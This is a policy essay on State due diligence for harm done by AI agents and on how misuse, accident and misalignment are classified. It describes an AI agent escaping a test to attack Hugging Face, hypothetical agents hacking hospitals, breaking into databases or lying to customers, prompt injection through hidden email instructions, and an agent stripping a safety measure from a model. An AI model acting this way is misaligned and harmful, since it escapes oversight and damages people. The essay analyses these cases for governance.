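Some States already feared in 2004 that Resolution 1540 could lead to coercive measures against them, and the way it was drafted didn't help. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* recalls that the Council's five permanent members discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members or the public. An appendix published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, raises the question of whether the Council was exceeding its authority. Fifteen governments had, in effect, written a law for all the others. Extending the resolution to AI would revive that complaint, and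 either the United States or China could veto the extension.

Compliance also varies with governments' resources. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, and acknowledges that some States lack the laws, experience or money to carry them out. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) helps these States, but says it can do so only with voluntary contributions. The Council set up the monitoring committee for no more than two years, but the committee will have existed for about 28 years by the end of its current mandate.

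### Due diligence from smoke to greenhouse gases

In international law, due diligence is an obligation of conduct that falls on States. A State must take all reasonable and appropriate measures to prevent harm, but it doesn't have to succeed (Roma Tre University, 2025). Companies use the same term for checks on their own business. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, for example, describes advice to firms on managing the risks of the AI they develop or use.

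Due diligence in international law took shape in a dispute over smoke from a Canadian company's smelter. Sulfur dioxide from the smelter drifted into Washington State and damaged crops, trees and soil. In 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to set up a tribunal. According to the UN Environment Programme, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932.

In its second decision, in 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal held that no State may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. The injury must be serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company owned the smelter and nobody had wanted to hurt American farmers.

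The Corfu Channel case involved a deliberate act, but the court never learned who committed it. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept and considered safe. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016). Britain accused Albania of laying the mines or conspiring with Yugoslavia to have them laid. The International Court of Justice (1949) found insufficient proof of either and concluded that the minelayers "remain unknown", but it still held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

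The judges did not assume that a State knows about everything in its territory. But because a foreign victim often can't gather evidence there, they accepted circumstantial evidence that left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines.

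A lookout had reported the British ships about two hours before the first explosion, so Albania had time to warn them, but didn't. The court said that every State has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other States.

Argentina had less success in the Pulp Mills case, which concerned a Uruguayan mill that had operated since November 2007 on the river between the two countries. The International Court of Justice (2010) found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules in a 1975 treaty on the river. But it found no breach of the duty to protect the river itself. The judges saw "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*).

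The standard in that case was still demanding. A State must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant environmental damage to its neighbour. It must pass good rules and enforce them vigilantly. Before it allows an industrial project that could seriously affect a shared river, it must have the likely effects assessed.

Between the two judgments, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a general version of the duty. Its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover lawful but hazardous activities, such as running a chemical plant. Article 3, quoted in UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), requires the State where the activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or at least minimise the risk. The articles are not a treaty, and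 they apply only to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. They might therefore cover an AI agent that opened the gates of a dam but not one that corrupted a bank's records.

The International Court of Justice's most detailed account of due diligence is about climate change, where the harm comes from countless ordinary activities in every country. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which answers questions from the General Assembly, the court held that emitting greenhouse gases isn't wrongful in itself, but that a State's failure to take appropriate measures against the resulting harm can be. It called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent".

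How much care a State must take depends partly on how likely and serious the harm is. It also depends on scientific knowledge, available technology, international standards and the State's own capabilities. Where there are "plausible indications" of a risk, a State can't ignore it merely because the science is uncertain.

### The State's own failure

Attribution means treating someone's conduct as the conduct of a State. The official acts of ministries, soldiers and other parts of the government count as acts of the State, as does the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If hackers attack a hospital, the victims must connect the hackers to a government before they can hold that government responsible for the attack itself.

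These rules can cover some AI agents. Marques (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* that States increasingly use AI to find vulnerabilities and support cyber operations. If a ministry's AI agent went beyond its instructions during such an operation, the ministry would probably still be responsible, as it is when a soldier disobeys orders while acting as a soldier. If a private company's AI agent did the same and no government had directed or controlled the company, there would be no State conduct.

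Due diligence avoids this search because the State answers for its own failure. In the climate opinion, the judges said that a State may be responsible for not regulating private companies even though the companies' conduct isn't its own. According to UNIDIR, the court had similarly held Iran responsible in the case about the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, because Iran failed to protect the embassy and its staff when Iran knew of the danger and could have acted.

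This is why due diligence doesn't require a wrongdoer. The Corfu Channel judges didn't have to identify the minelayers, and the fumes in Trail Smelter weren't meant to harm anyone. In all four test cases, the government of the country where the AI agent runs faces similar questions about what it knew or should have known, what it could have done, and what it did. A malicious operator may make the danger easier to foresee, but the victims don't have to prove there was one.

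### An AI agent that damages hospitals abroad

Suppose a Portuguese company uses an AI agent to find spare computing power and resell it. The company goes bankrupt, but the agent keeps running on prepaid servers in Portugal. It breaks into the networks of three hospitals in Morocco to use their computers, and this disables their laboratory systems for 40 hours. Doctors postpone operations and several patients suffer lasting harm.

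This is case 4, since nobody directed the AI agent. The company was private and the Portuguese government had no part in its work, so the attack itself isn't an act of Portugal. Morocco would have to show that Portugal failed to exercise due diligence.

First, Morocco would need to establish that a duty of this kind applies. The UN norms on cyberspace fit this case badly, although they seem the obvious source. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed that States should not knowingly let their territory be used for "internationally wrongful acts" committed by computer. Their successors' 2021 report refers to "another State or non-State actor" using the technology, and in this case nobody is using it. The norms are also voluntary, though some governments argue that due diligence is already binding in cyberspace.

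The Trail Smelter rule suits Morocco's case better, because smoke also causes harm that no one intends. But that rule grew up around pollution, and it is unclear how far it extends to other kinds of harm. The barrister Penelope Ridings, whom the International Law Commission appointed in 2025 to study due diligence, asked in a lecture whether the court has allowed for a general duty not to harm other States, or whether due diligence is only a standard for fulfilling other duties. If it is only a standard, Morocco would have to identify another duty to which it applies.

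If the duty applies, Morocco would have to address whether Portugal could have foreseen the attack. Portugal probably didn't know about this particular AI agent beforehand. The location of the servers doesn't by itself prove knowledge, and under the 2021 report, governments aren't expected to monitor everything that happens on computers in their territory. A lookout can see ships laying mines 500 metres away, but an observer outside a data centre can't see what an AI agent is doing.

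Morocco could argue that Portugal should have known about the general danger. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, says that the duty has long depended on both actual notice and the vigilance expected of a good government. He adds that a State should know more as technology improves.

Morocco could point to public reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Portugal could reply that no owner had abandoned those agents. That is a fair point about the specific danger of abandoned agents, but a weak reason for having taken no precautions.

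Once Morocco tells Portugal about the attack, knowledge is much easier to prove. Under the 2021 report, notice in good faith is enough.

Morocco must also show that Portugal had the capacity to act. Portuguese authorities can presumably order a data centre in the country to disconnect a customer. They would have less power if the AI agent had already copied itself to servers abroad. Capacity also depends on money and expertise, since the climate opinion requires more of States with developed economies and institutions. A much poorer country might not be in breach if the same thing happened there.

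Finally, Morocco has to compare what Portugal did with what was reasonable. Before the attack, Portugal should have had suitable laws and a working system to enforce them. For example, it might have required data centres to keep a contact person for each account and to suspend accounts when a company closes. No international court has ordered a State to adopt such a rule for AI agents. But under the climate opinion, States are expected to use readily available technology against a known risk, and the means to suspend an account are readily available. After the attack began, Portugal should have investigated, tried to stop the AI agent and warned other likely victims.

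If Portugal failed to do this, Morocco could seek compensation for damage with a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link to the failure. Suppose the systems were down for 40 hours, Morocco alerted Portugal after the first six, and a competent authority would have restored them within another four by disconnecting the AI agent. Portugal's inaction would then account for the last 30 hours. To claim for the first ten as well, Morocco would have to prove that better regulation would have prevented the attack, which is much harder.

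If Portugal had instead had sensible rules and disconnected the servers within four hours, it would have met its duty, but the hospitals would still have lost ten hours of laboratory work. The law on wrongful acts doesn't cover harm from lawful activities carried out with due care, according to a United Nations introduction to the Commission's work on liability. In 2006 the Commission adopted separate principles on who should bear such losses, but these don't bind governments either.

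Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that in work on AI generally, scholars have made considerable progress on identifying and preventing harm but have paid too little attention to compensation and liability afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders.

A State may also breach its duty without any harm occurring, because the duty concerns the State's conduct. In principle, Portugal's failure to regulate abandoned AI agents could be wrongful before one of them attacked anybody. Portugal would owe no compensation, but it would still have to regulate the agents.

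Portugal may not be the only country that could be held responsible. If the company had been Spanish and the model American, Spain might have had better control over the bankruptcy, and the United States over how the developer tested the model. Roma Tre University says the control that creates a duty can be indirect, partial or even potential. In the climate opinion, the court accepted that an injured State can pursue one responsible State without pursuing all the others. But a broad idea of control could make almost every country with a large technology industry answerable for AI agents worldwide, and governments would probably resist that.

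### Why the duty is hard to enforce

Even governments that accept the duty may disagree about what it requires. Oyarzábal calls reasonableness "crucial but indeterminate", and notes that an International Law Association study group on due diligence stopped work because it couldn't find a workable way to compare different fields of law. The Commission began its own study in 2026 with an introductory report. Most of the detailed practice available to it comes from environmental law, which Oyarzábal warns against simply treating as a template. Governments have measured pollutants such as sulfur dioxide for decades, but they have no agreed way to measure how often an AI agent oversteps its instructions.

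A duty to take reasonable measures is vague enough that it can cover AI agents without a new treaty and become stricter as governments learn more about the risks. But a government can't determine from the judgments whether it must currently register AI agents, inspect data centres or merely answer complaints.

Adjusting the standard to each country's capabilities is fair to poor countries but could leave victims unprotected. An operator might even choose to run risky AI agents where the authorities are least able to intervene. Under the climate opinion, a lack of means doesn't excuse undue delay or exempt a State altogether, which limits this problem somewhat. Oyarzábal also wants the Commission to consider how international cooperation could help States that can't meet the standard alone. A technician from a richer country might help the hospitals more than a finding that the host government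 had done its best.

Evidence is a problem even when the host government is rich. In the hospital example, the most useful records would be on the Portuguese servers and in the bankrupt company's files. The Corfu Channel judgment would let Morocco rely on circumstantial evidence, but Morocco would still have to convince the judges that no other explanation was reasonable. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina could identify the mill and sample the river, but it still failed to prove that Uruguay had lacked diligence. Cariboni thought the clearest result of that case was to expose how weak the rules against polluting the river were. Weak rules on AI agents would also make a lack of diligence hard to prove, because a data centre that doesn't have to keep logs may have none to hand over.

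Morocco might also have no court to go to. The Trail Smelter tribunal existed because Canada and the United States agreed to create it, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Advisory opinions don't need that consent, but they aren't binding. Even if Morocco won a judgment, it might get only a declaration that the other state had broken the rules, which is all Argentina got for Uruguay's procedural breaches.

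Human rights law may give the patients another route. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report in which the UN's human rights office calls on States to prevent, assess and remedy AI's risks from design to operation. Oyarzábal notes that human rights bodies increasingly expect States to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad. The patients would still need a body that could hear a complaint against Portugal from people who had never been there.

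## Misuse and accident as categories of AI harm

AI policy has mostly divided harms into misuse, where someone intended the harm, and accidents, where no one did. But a government can fail in its due diligence in either case.

### How the split entered AI policy

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. The definition doesn't require a malfunction or assume that the designers were careful, so it covers an AI agent that chooses a harmful means to a lawful goal, as in case 2.

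*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) deals with people who set out to harm others. Its definition of malicious use includes attackers who compromise someone else's AI system, so it covers the outsider in case 3 as well as the operator in case 1. Dario Amodei, who led the 2016 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, was one of its 26 authors.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach by February 2019. Governments adopted a similar division at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where they agreed, in the UK Government's words, that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that endorsed the summit's declaration.

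### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Policymakers then concentrate on punishing culprits and fixing systems, and may overlook the incentives behind them.

Their main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its rivals. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

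A technology can also contribute to harm when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Some historians argue that railways helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural when changing one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the avalanche off.

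The Uber crash only partly fits that description. If the engineers had left the brake on, the victim might have lived, but whoever made the next decision would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want to add a structural view to the older categories rather than replace them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also looks beyond the technology. It matches three of the 2016 problems with real cases and examines what the technical categories missed.

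Companies that use AI agents face similar pressures. A retailer that has a person approve every message to customers must pay for that person's time, and a competitor that skips the approval can charge less. Punishing one manager after an AI agent invents a cancellation fee would not remove the pressure to skip approval, but a rule requiring every retailer to have a person approve these messages would.

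### Three current sets of categories

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, lists four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent; mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm; and structural risks. The paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, cites his 2019 article in its account of structural risks. According to the paper, the four areas overlap and don't cover every risk.

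When an AI agent pursues a harmful course by itself, the harm counts as misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the system "knew". The paper uses "know" broadly. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it couldn't put the reason into words. Researchers might find such a reason by examining the model's internal activity. A reason that lies only in the surroundings doesn't count, as when a system tells a joke about death without being told that the user is at a funeral.

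Under this definition, the invented cancellation fee is misalignment if something in the model or its training led it to lie. If the company's price list still contained an old fee and the AI agent repeated it, the harm would count as a mistake, even though customers would lose the same amount of money.

DeepMind leaves mistakes out of its research plan because it expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from them unlikely. But it recognises two exceptions, military uses and research in which an AI system unknowingly develops something dangerous. The cattle virus that turned out to infect pigs could be a small example of the second, so the mistakes DeepMind leaves out include some of what biosafety boards worry about most.

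When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it listed "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also separates accidents from misalignment. An AI agent's lies to customers would have counted as an accident under the 2016 definition, but they don't under these newer definitions if the agent knows it is lying. Usage still varies, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "accidental" for all unintended harm, including harm from a system that does its assigned task well.

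The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) divides AI risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. When an AI agent chooses a harmful course, that counts as a malfunction. The harm comes under reliability if people can still stop the agent, and under loss of control if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, so the two headings differ mainly in severity.

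The *International AI Safety Report* classifies loss of control as a malfunction even if a person directs an AI system to undermine human control, whether out of malice or because they think people should have less control. It lists prompt injection under both malfunctions and malicious use, because an attacker causes the system to fail.

Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked from real events. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used more than 200 incidents to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of another 200. Three are intentional:

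- harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do harm
- misuse, where a user turns an ordinary system to harm
- attacks on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors and biased output
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, where a working system causes harm because of the setting in which someone uses it

Hoffmann's example of integration harm is a Starbucks scheduling system that matched shifts to the expected number of customers. This harmed staff, whose hours varied widely and changed at short notice. None of the six mechanisms specifically covers an AI agent that pursues a harmful course. Most such cases would probably count as AI failures, but if a supervisor ignored a warning, the case would also count as a failure of oversight.

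The four test cases fit the three sets of categories roughly as follows:

| Case | Google DeepMind | *International AI Safety Report* | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A malicious operator orders the harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse or harm by design |
| 2. A lawful operator's AI agent chooses a harmful means | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction | AI failure or integration harm |
| 3. An outsider redirects the AI agent | Misuse, if the outsider counts as a user | Malicious use and malfunction | Attack on an AI system |
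| 4. Nobody directs the AI agent | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction | AI failure or failure of oversight |

All three agree about case 1. None clearly separates case 2 from case 4, although a company that gave no relevant instruction is in a different position from one whose AI agent disobeyed it.

### Two questions behind the split

The division into misuse and accidents combines two questions. One is whether any human intended the harm. The other is whether the system did what its operator wanted. "Misuse" suggests that the answer to both is yes, and "accident" suggests that it is no. But the answers can differ:

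| | The system did what its operator wanted | The system did not do what its operator wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intended the harm** | Case 1 | Case 3 |
| **Nobody intended the harm** | Case 2, judged by the goal | Case 4 |

In case 3, the stranger who hides instructions in an email intends the harm, but the family that operates the AI agent does not. Calling this misuse draws attention to the stranger, whom the police may never find, while calling it an accident draws attention to the agent's weakness, which the developer may be able to fix.

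How to classify case 2 depends on what "wanted" means. The manager wanted fewer cancellations and got them, so in that sense the AI agent succeeded. But the manager would presumably have objected to the lie, and by that standard the agent failed, which would put case 2 beside case 4. The Starbucks system more clearly does what its operator wants while causing harm that nobody intended.

Case 4 has a similar difficulty. A forgotten AI agent that keeps ordering stock for a closed shop is following its last instructions exactly, but the owner no longer wants the stock. The table works best for an AI agent with a present operator and clear instructions.

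### The word "accident"

Krueger (2023) objected to the split in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He was writing about human extinction, but much of the argument applies to smaller harms. He expects developers to release AI systems recklessly unless regulated. He argues that calling the result an accident makes a known risk sound like bad luck and excuses the people who took it. Calling it misuse is also wrong, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though many people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

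Several people who replied didn't think the word "accident" excuses anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that an official commission investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse companies, since it suggests no particular organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think more careful developers were the whole solution.

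Others sided with Krueger or had different complaints. Olivier Coutu said that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests the driver shouldn't be blamed. Rob Bensinger mainly worried that the word sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate. But he opposed "recklessness" as a replacement, because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning wasn't about them.

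The disagreement is partly about English usage, and both sides have good examples. The stronger evidence for Krueger is a later definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which limits accidents to cases in which developers had good intentions and followed "reasonable safety practices". If a developer skips the usual tests and its AI agent unknowingly causes harm, the result is not an accident under that definition. It isn't misuse or misalignment either, so harm caused by careless developers fits none of the categories.

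The 2016 definition avoids this gap because it doesn't depend on how careful people were. Using "accident" for any harm that nobody intended, and then asking separately about care, would answer most of Krueger's complaint about blame, but not his broader complaint that two categories leave too much out. Byrnes agreed with the broader complaint and gave the example of a war in which both sides use AI systems that follow their orders and everyone dies in the crossfire, though neither side wanted that outcome.

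Byrnes still wanted a way to say whether the people who switched on a system had intended the harm. He finds that newcomers who hear a warning about AI killing people assume that someone must have told the AI to kill, even after he has explained many times that he means something else. Export officials and weapons inspectors, whose rules mostly assume a wrongdoer, might make the same assumption.

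### Misuse that looks like misalignment

Richard Ngo wants to go further and stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk that he called a provocation, he argues that people will misuse AI agents by telling them to do something harmful on their own. After that instruction, events may look much the same as if the agent had chosen the harmful course itself.

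The following four invented scenarios vary how much the operator leaves to the AI agent. In each, the agent breaks into a competitor's database and copies a price list.

1. A trader chooses the competitor, finds the weakness and dictates every command.
2. The trader orders the AI agent to steal the competitor's price list and leaves the method to it.
3. The trader asks for the prices "by any means" and doesn't ask how the AI agent got them.
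4. The trader asks for a comparison of public prices, and the AI agent breaks in when it reaches a login page.

The competitor might find the same traces in its records in all four scenarios. The trader intended the theft in scenarios 1 and 2 but not in scenario 4. Scenario 3 is harder to classify, since the trader may not have wanted a break-in but was willing to risk one. Stopping the trader would prevent the first three thefts, while a barrier that keeps the AI agent out of other companies' databases could prevent all four.

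Ngo argues on technical grounds that defences against misuse and misalignment overlap. A developer that monitors users for harmful requests can use much of the same equipment to monitor the AI system. Detecting a model that has secretly adopted different goals resembles detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour. In both cases, some input makes the model act very differently from before.

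Ngo argues that, for governance, the size of the actor matters more than whether a human or an AI system is in charge. If the danger is terrorists making biological weapons, a government might want to keep powerful models out of public hands. But a military that makes such weapons will have AI anyway, and public models might then help the defenders. Likewise, a misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one used throughout a major army.

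He therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and lawbreaking companies are examples. Investigators often wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge.

Ngo is right that many barriers work the same way whether or not a human intends the harm. But people sometimes stay involved after the first instruction. Human control mattered in the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, because people kept approving the main steps.

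Ngo's coalition also leaves out most of cases 2 and 4. The retailer's AI agent was working to retain customers, and the pesticide company's was looking for a better way to kill beetles. Neither was trying to gain power. His proposal is more useful for large, organised threats than for an honest company whose AI agent does something dangerous.

### Tracing AI agents to their owners

Even if intent matters, the people responding to an incident may not be able to determine it. *Who Owns This Agent?* explains that the evidence is divided between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the AI agent did, but not who deployed it or which company supplied the model. The hosting company can see the account and the model's inputs, but not what happened to the victim.

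In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and contained an attack, but couldn't tell from the traffic where it came from or whether a criminal had ordered it. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. It became clear that an OpenAI agent had escaped from the test and carried out the attack only when the two investigations connected.

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the account behind an AI agent:

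1. A victim reports the incident to an authorised body, such as the police.
2. That body places a distinctive marker where the AI agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a message to it.
3. It asks companies that host models to search their records for the marker around the time when the AI agent read it.
4. A company that finds the marker identifies the session and account, and can then warn the operator or suspend the account.

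This doesn't require operators to register their AI agents in advance, but it works only for models that a company hosts and logs. It wouldn't cover an operator who runs a model on their own computers.

Finding the account doesn't establish what its owner intended, but the records may contain the owner's instructions, which would be better evidence than anything the victim has. An order to steal a price list would point to case 1, and an order to compare public prices would point to case 2. An order to get the prices "by any means" would be ambiguous. If the account was stolen, it would point to the wrong person.

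The method also depends on intent, because a malicious operator may try to remove the marker. *Who Owns This Agent?* therefore uses different markers for honest and malicious operators. The authorised body may not know at that stage which kind it is looking for, so it would be safest to prepare for a malicious one.

### What motive still determines

The best argument for keeping the split is that some measures work only on people with a motive to cause harm. The DeepMind paper explains that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it unattractive, for instance with the threat of prison. That threat can discourage the malicious operator in case 1 or the outsider in case 3. It can also make honest operators more careful, but they have no harmful plan to deter. Vetting likewise finds nothing in case 2, where the operator is honest.

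According to the DeepMind paper, AI may weaken deterrence even against malicious people by helping them avoid detection and reducing their need for accomplices, who might refuse to take part. These are reasons to strengthen the measures aimed at malicious people, which requires knowing which measures those are.

Someone using the name zeshen replied to Krueger with a similar argument about guns. Safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, but preventing school shootings takes laws and security, and preventing wars takes diplomacy. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns. He didn't explain why, but one difference is that an AI agent, unlike a gun, may choose a target, so the comparison suits case 1 better than case 2.

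### Where the split still works

The split between misuse and accident is a poor guide to blame. It rests on the reasonable premise that intending harm is usually worse than causing it unintentionally, but people who didn't intend harm aren't necessarily blameless. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of obvious dangers between unforeseeable harm and deliberate harm. The trader who asked for prices "by any means" belongs somewhere in the middle. An investigator needs to know what the trader expected and what precautions they took, which the labels "misuse" and "accident" don't convey.

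The distinction between misuse and accident is useful for choosing safeguards when planning, but less so in an emergency. Different causes largely do call for different safeguards. Hoffmann notes that security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm. Trying to stop misuse through the model alone also has a drawback, since a model trained never to write fraudulent emails may become worse at writing honest ones. A company that knows it is facing case 2 can avoid that drawback by limiting what its AI agent may do.

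The other premise is that whoever chooses the safeguard knows the motive, but during an attack they often don't. Hugging Face had to contain the intruding AI agent before knowing whose it was. In such cases, it makes sense to start with measures that work whatever the motive, such as disconnecting the agent, and to look for a culprit afterwards.

Counting incidents requires keeping the two questions separate. One incident can have several causes, which is why Hoffmann's totals add up to more than 200. She classified borderline harms as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. This is fair to the accused but can distort the totals. Suppose 30 of 100 incidents are clearly intentional, 50 are clearly unintentional and 20 are unclear. Under Hoffmann's rule, 70% would count as unintentional, although the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

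A database could avoid this by allowing "unknown" as an answer to whether anyone intended the harm. It could separately record whether the AI agent followed its operator's instructions. Sometimes investigators know that someone meant harm but not who. In 48 incidents in Hoffmann's sample, she couldn't tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built one to do harm.

The split between misuse and accident is most useful for allocating research, as long as misalignment has its own category. Training a model to pursue the right goals is a different problem from keeping a dangerous model away from criminals. According to the DeepMind paper, researchers can in principle detect misalignment by examining the model and its response to a given input. To detect misuse, they also have to look at who is using the model and for what. Ngo is right that monitoring helps with both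 problems, and DeepMind uses monitoring and access controls against both.

Another reason to distinguish misuse from accident is that progress on one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably pursues its user's goals will also do so for a malicious user.

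Suppose an AI agent performs 9,900 tasks for honest operators and receives 100 requests from fraudsters. It causes harm in 2% of the honest tasks and carries out 40% of the frauds, for a total of 238 harmful results. The developer then makes it more obedient. It now causes harm in 1% of the honest tasks but carries out 80% of the frauds, for a total of 179. The total has fallen by a quarter, but frauds have doubled from 40 to 80. A developer that tracked only the total would consider the change a success, even if each fraud did far more damage than a typical error.

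Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off could in principle be avoided by aligning AI systems in ways that don't increase misuse. They recommend combining alignment with good governance, more robust models, and controls that limit what an AI system can do.

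## Intent, capability and propensity as triggers for control

Every control needs a trigger, a fact that brings it into force. For harm involving AI agents, the trigger can be a person's intent (what they mean to do), a system's capability (what it is able to do), or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the opportunity). Similarly, a car rental firm can turn away a customer who seems to be planning a robbery, fit speed limiters to its cars, or withdraw a model whose brakes tend to fail.

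### Checking the person

Sellers cannot observe a customer's intent directly, so they look for signs that usually accompany an honest purpose, such as a real laboratory address or an employer who confirms the order. Suppliers of synthetic DNA have the most experience of this. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed what the technology could do. According to the Center for Health Security (2025), screening lets suppliers refuse particular sequences to people with no legitimate scientific reason to buy them.

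Vetted access to powerful AI models follows the same logic. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recommend "know-your-customer" checks for specialised biological models because the usual safeguard, leaving dangerous data out of the training, has become easier to undo. One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, undid such a safeguard in a weekend using an AI coding agent, which never refused or asked what the work was for. They think the danger in this case was low because better models were already public.

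Intent checks can wrongly pass a criminal with a stolen university account and wrongly reject an amateur who has a good reason but no institution. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) distinguishes the intent of a system's builder from that of its user. A system tuned to do harm is like a weapon, which is dangerous in any setting. A general-purpose system is more like a hammer, and its user's intent is often hard to discern and may change. The paper therefore suggests also considering the user's ability to do harm.

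In case 2, the check correctly finds that the operator is honest, and the harm happens anyway.

### Measuring what a system can do

Export lists already use capability as a trigger, since a listed laser needs a licence no matter who buys it. To assess an AI model's capability, a government can measure the inputs used to train it or test its outputs.

The US government tried the first method in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to any other country. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 29,000 of them would reach the threshold in 100 days.

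A threshold on training compute is easy to apply because the developer can calculate the amount before training starts, and an official can check it against the records without having to decide what makes a model dangerous.

The framework was mainly meant to keep models away from malicious users and hostile governments, although it quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. A model's capability determined whether an exporter needed a licence, but officials deciding whether to grant one would also consider the destination and the recipient's security.

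The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. It said the rules would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the framework placed in a second tier. These objections concern the effects of the whole framework, not whether 10²⁶ operations was a good threshold for identifying dangerous models.

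A fixed threshold for training compute may be a poor trigger for requiring a licence. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so the threshold covers less of the danger each year. Specialised models can also be powerful at a small fraction of the cost. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. They suspect that a shortage of biological data limits dangerous models more than computing does. The threshold could also cover low-risk models, so the developer of a model used only to draft emails might still need a licence.

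AI developers mostly use the second method, testing. Their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model had "high" cybersecurity capability if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's May 2026 framework also covers harmful manipulation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

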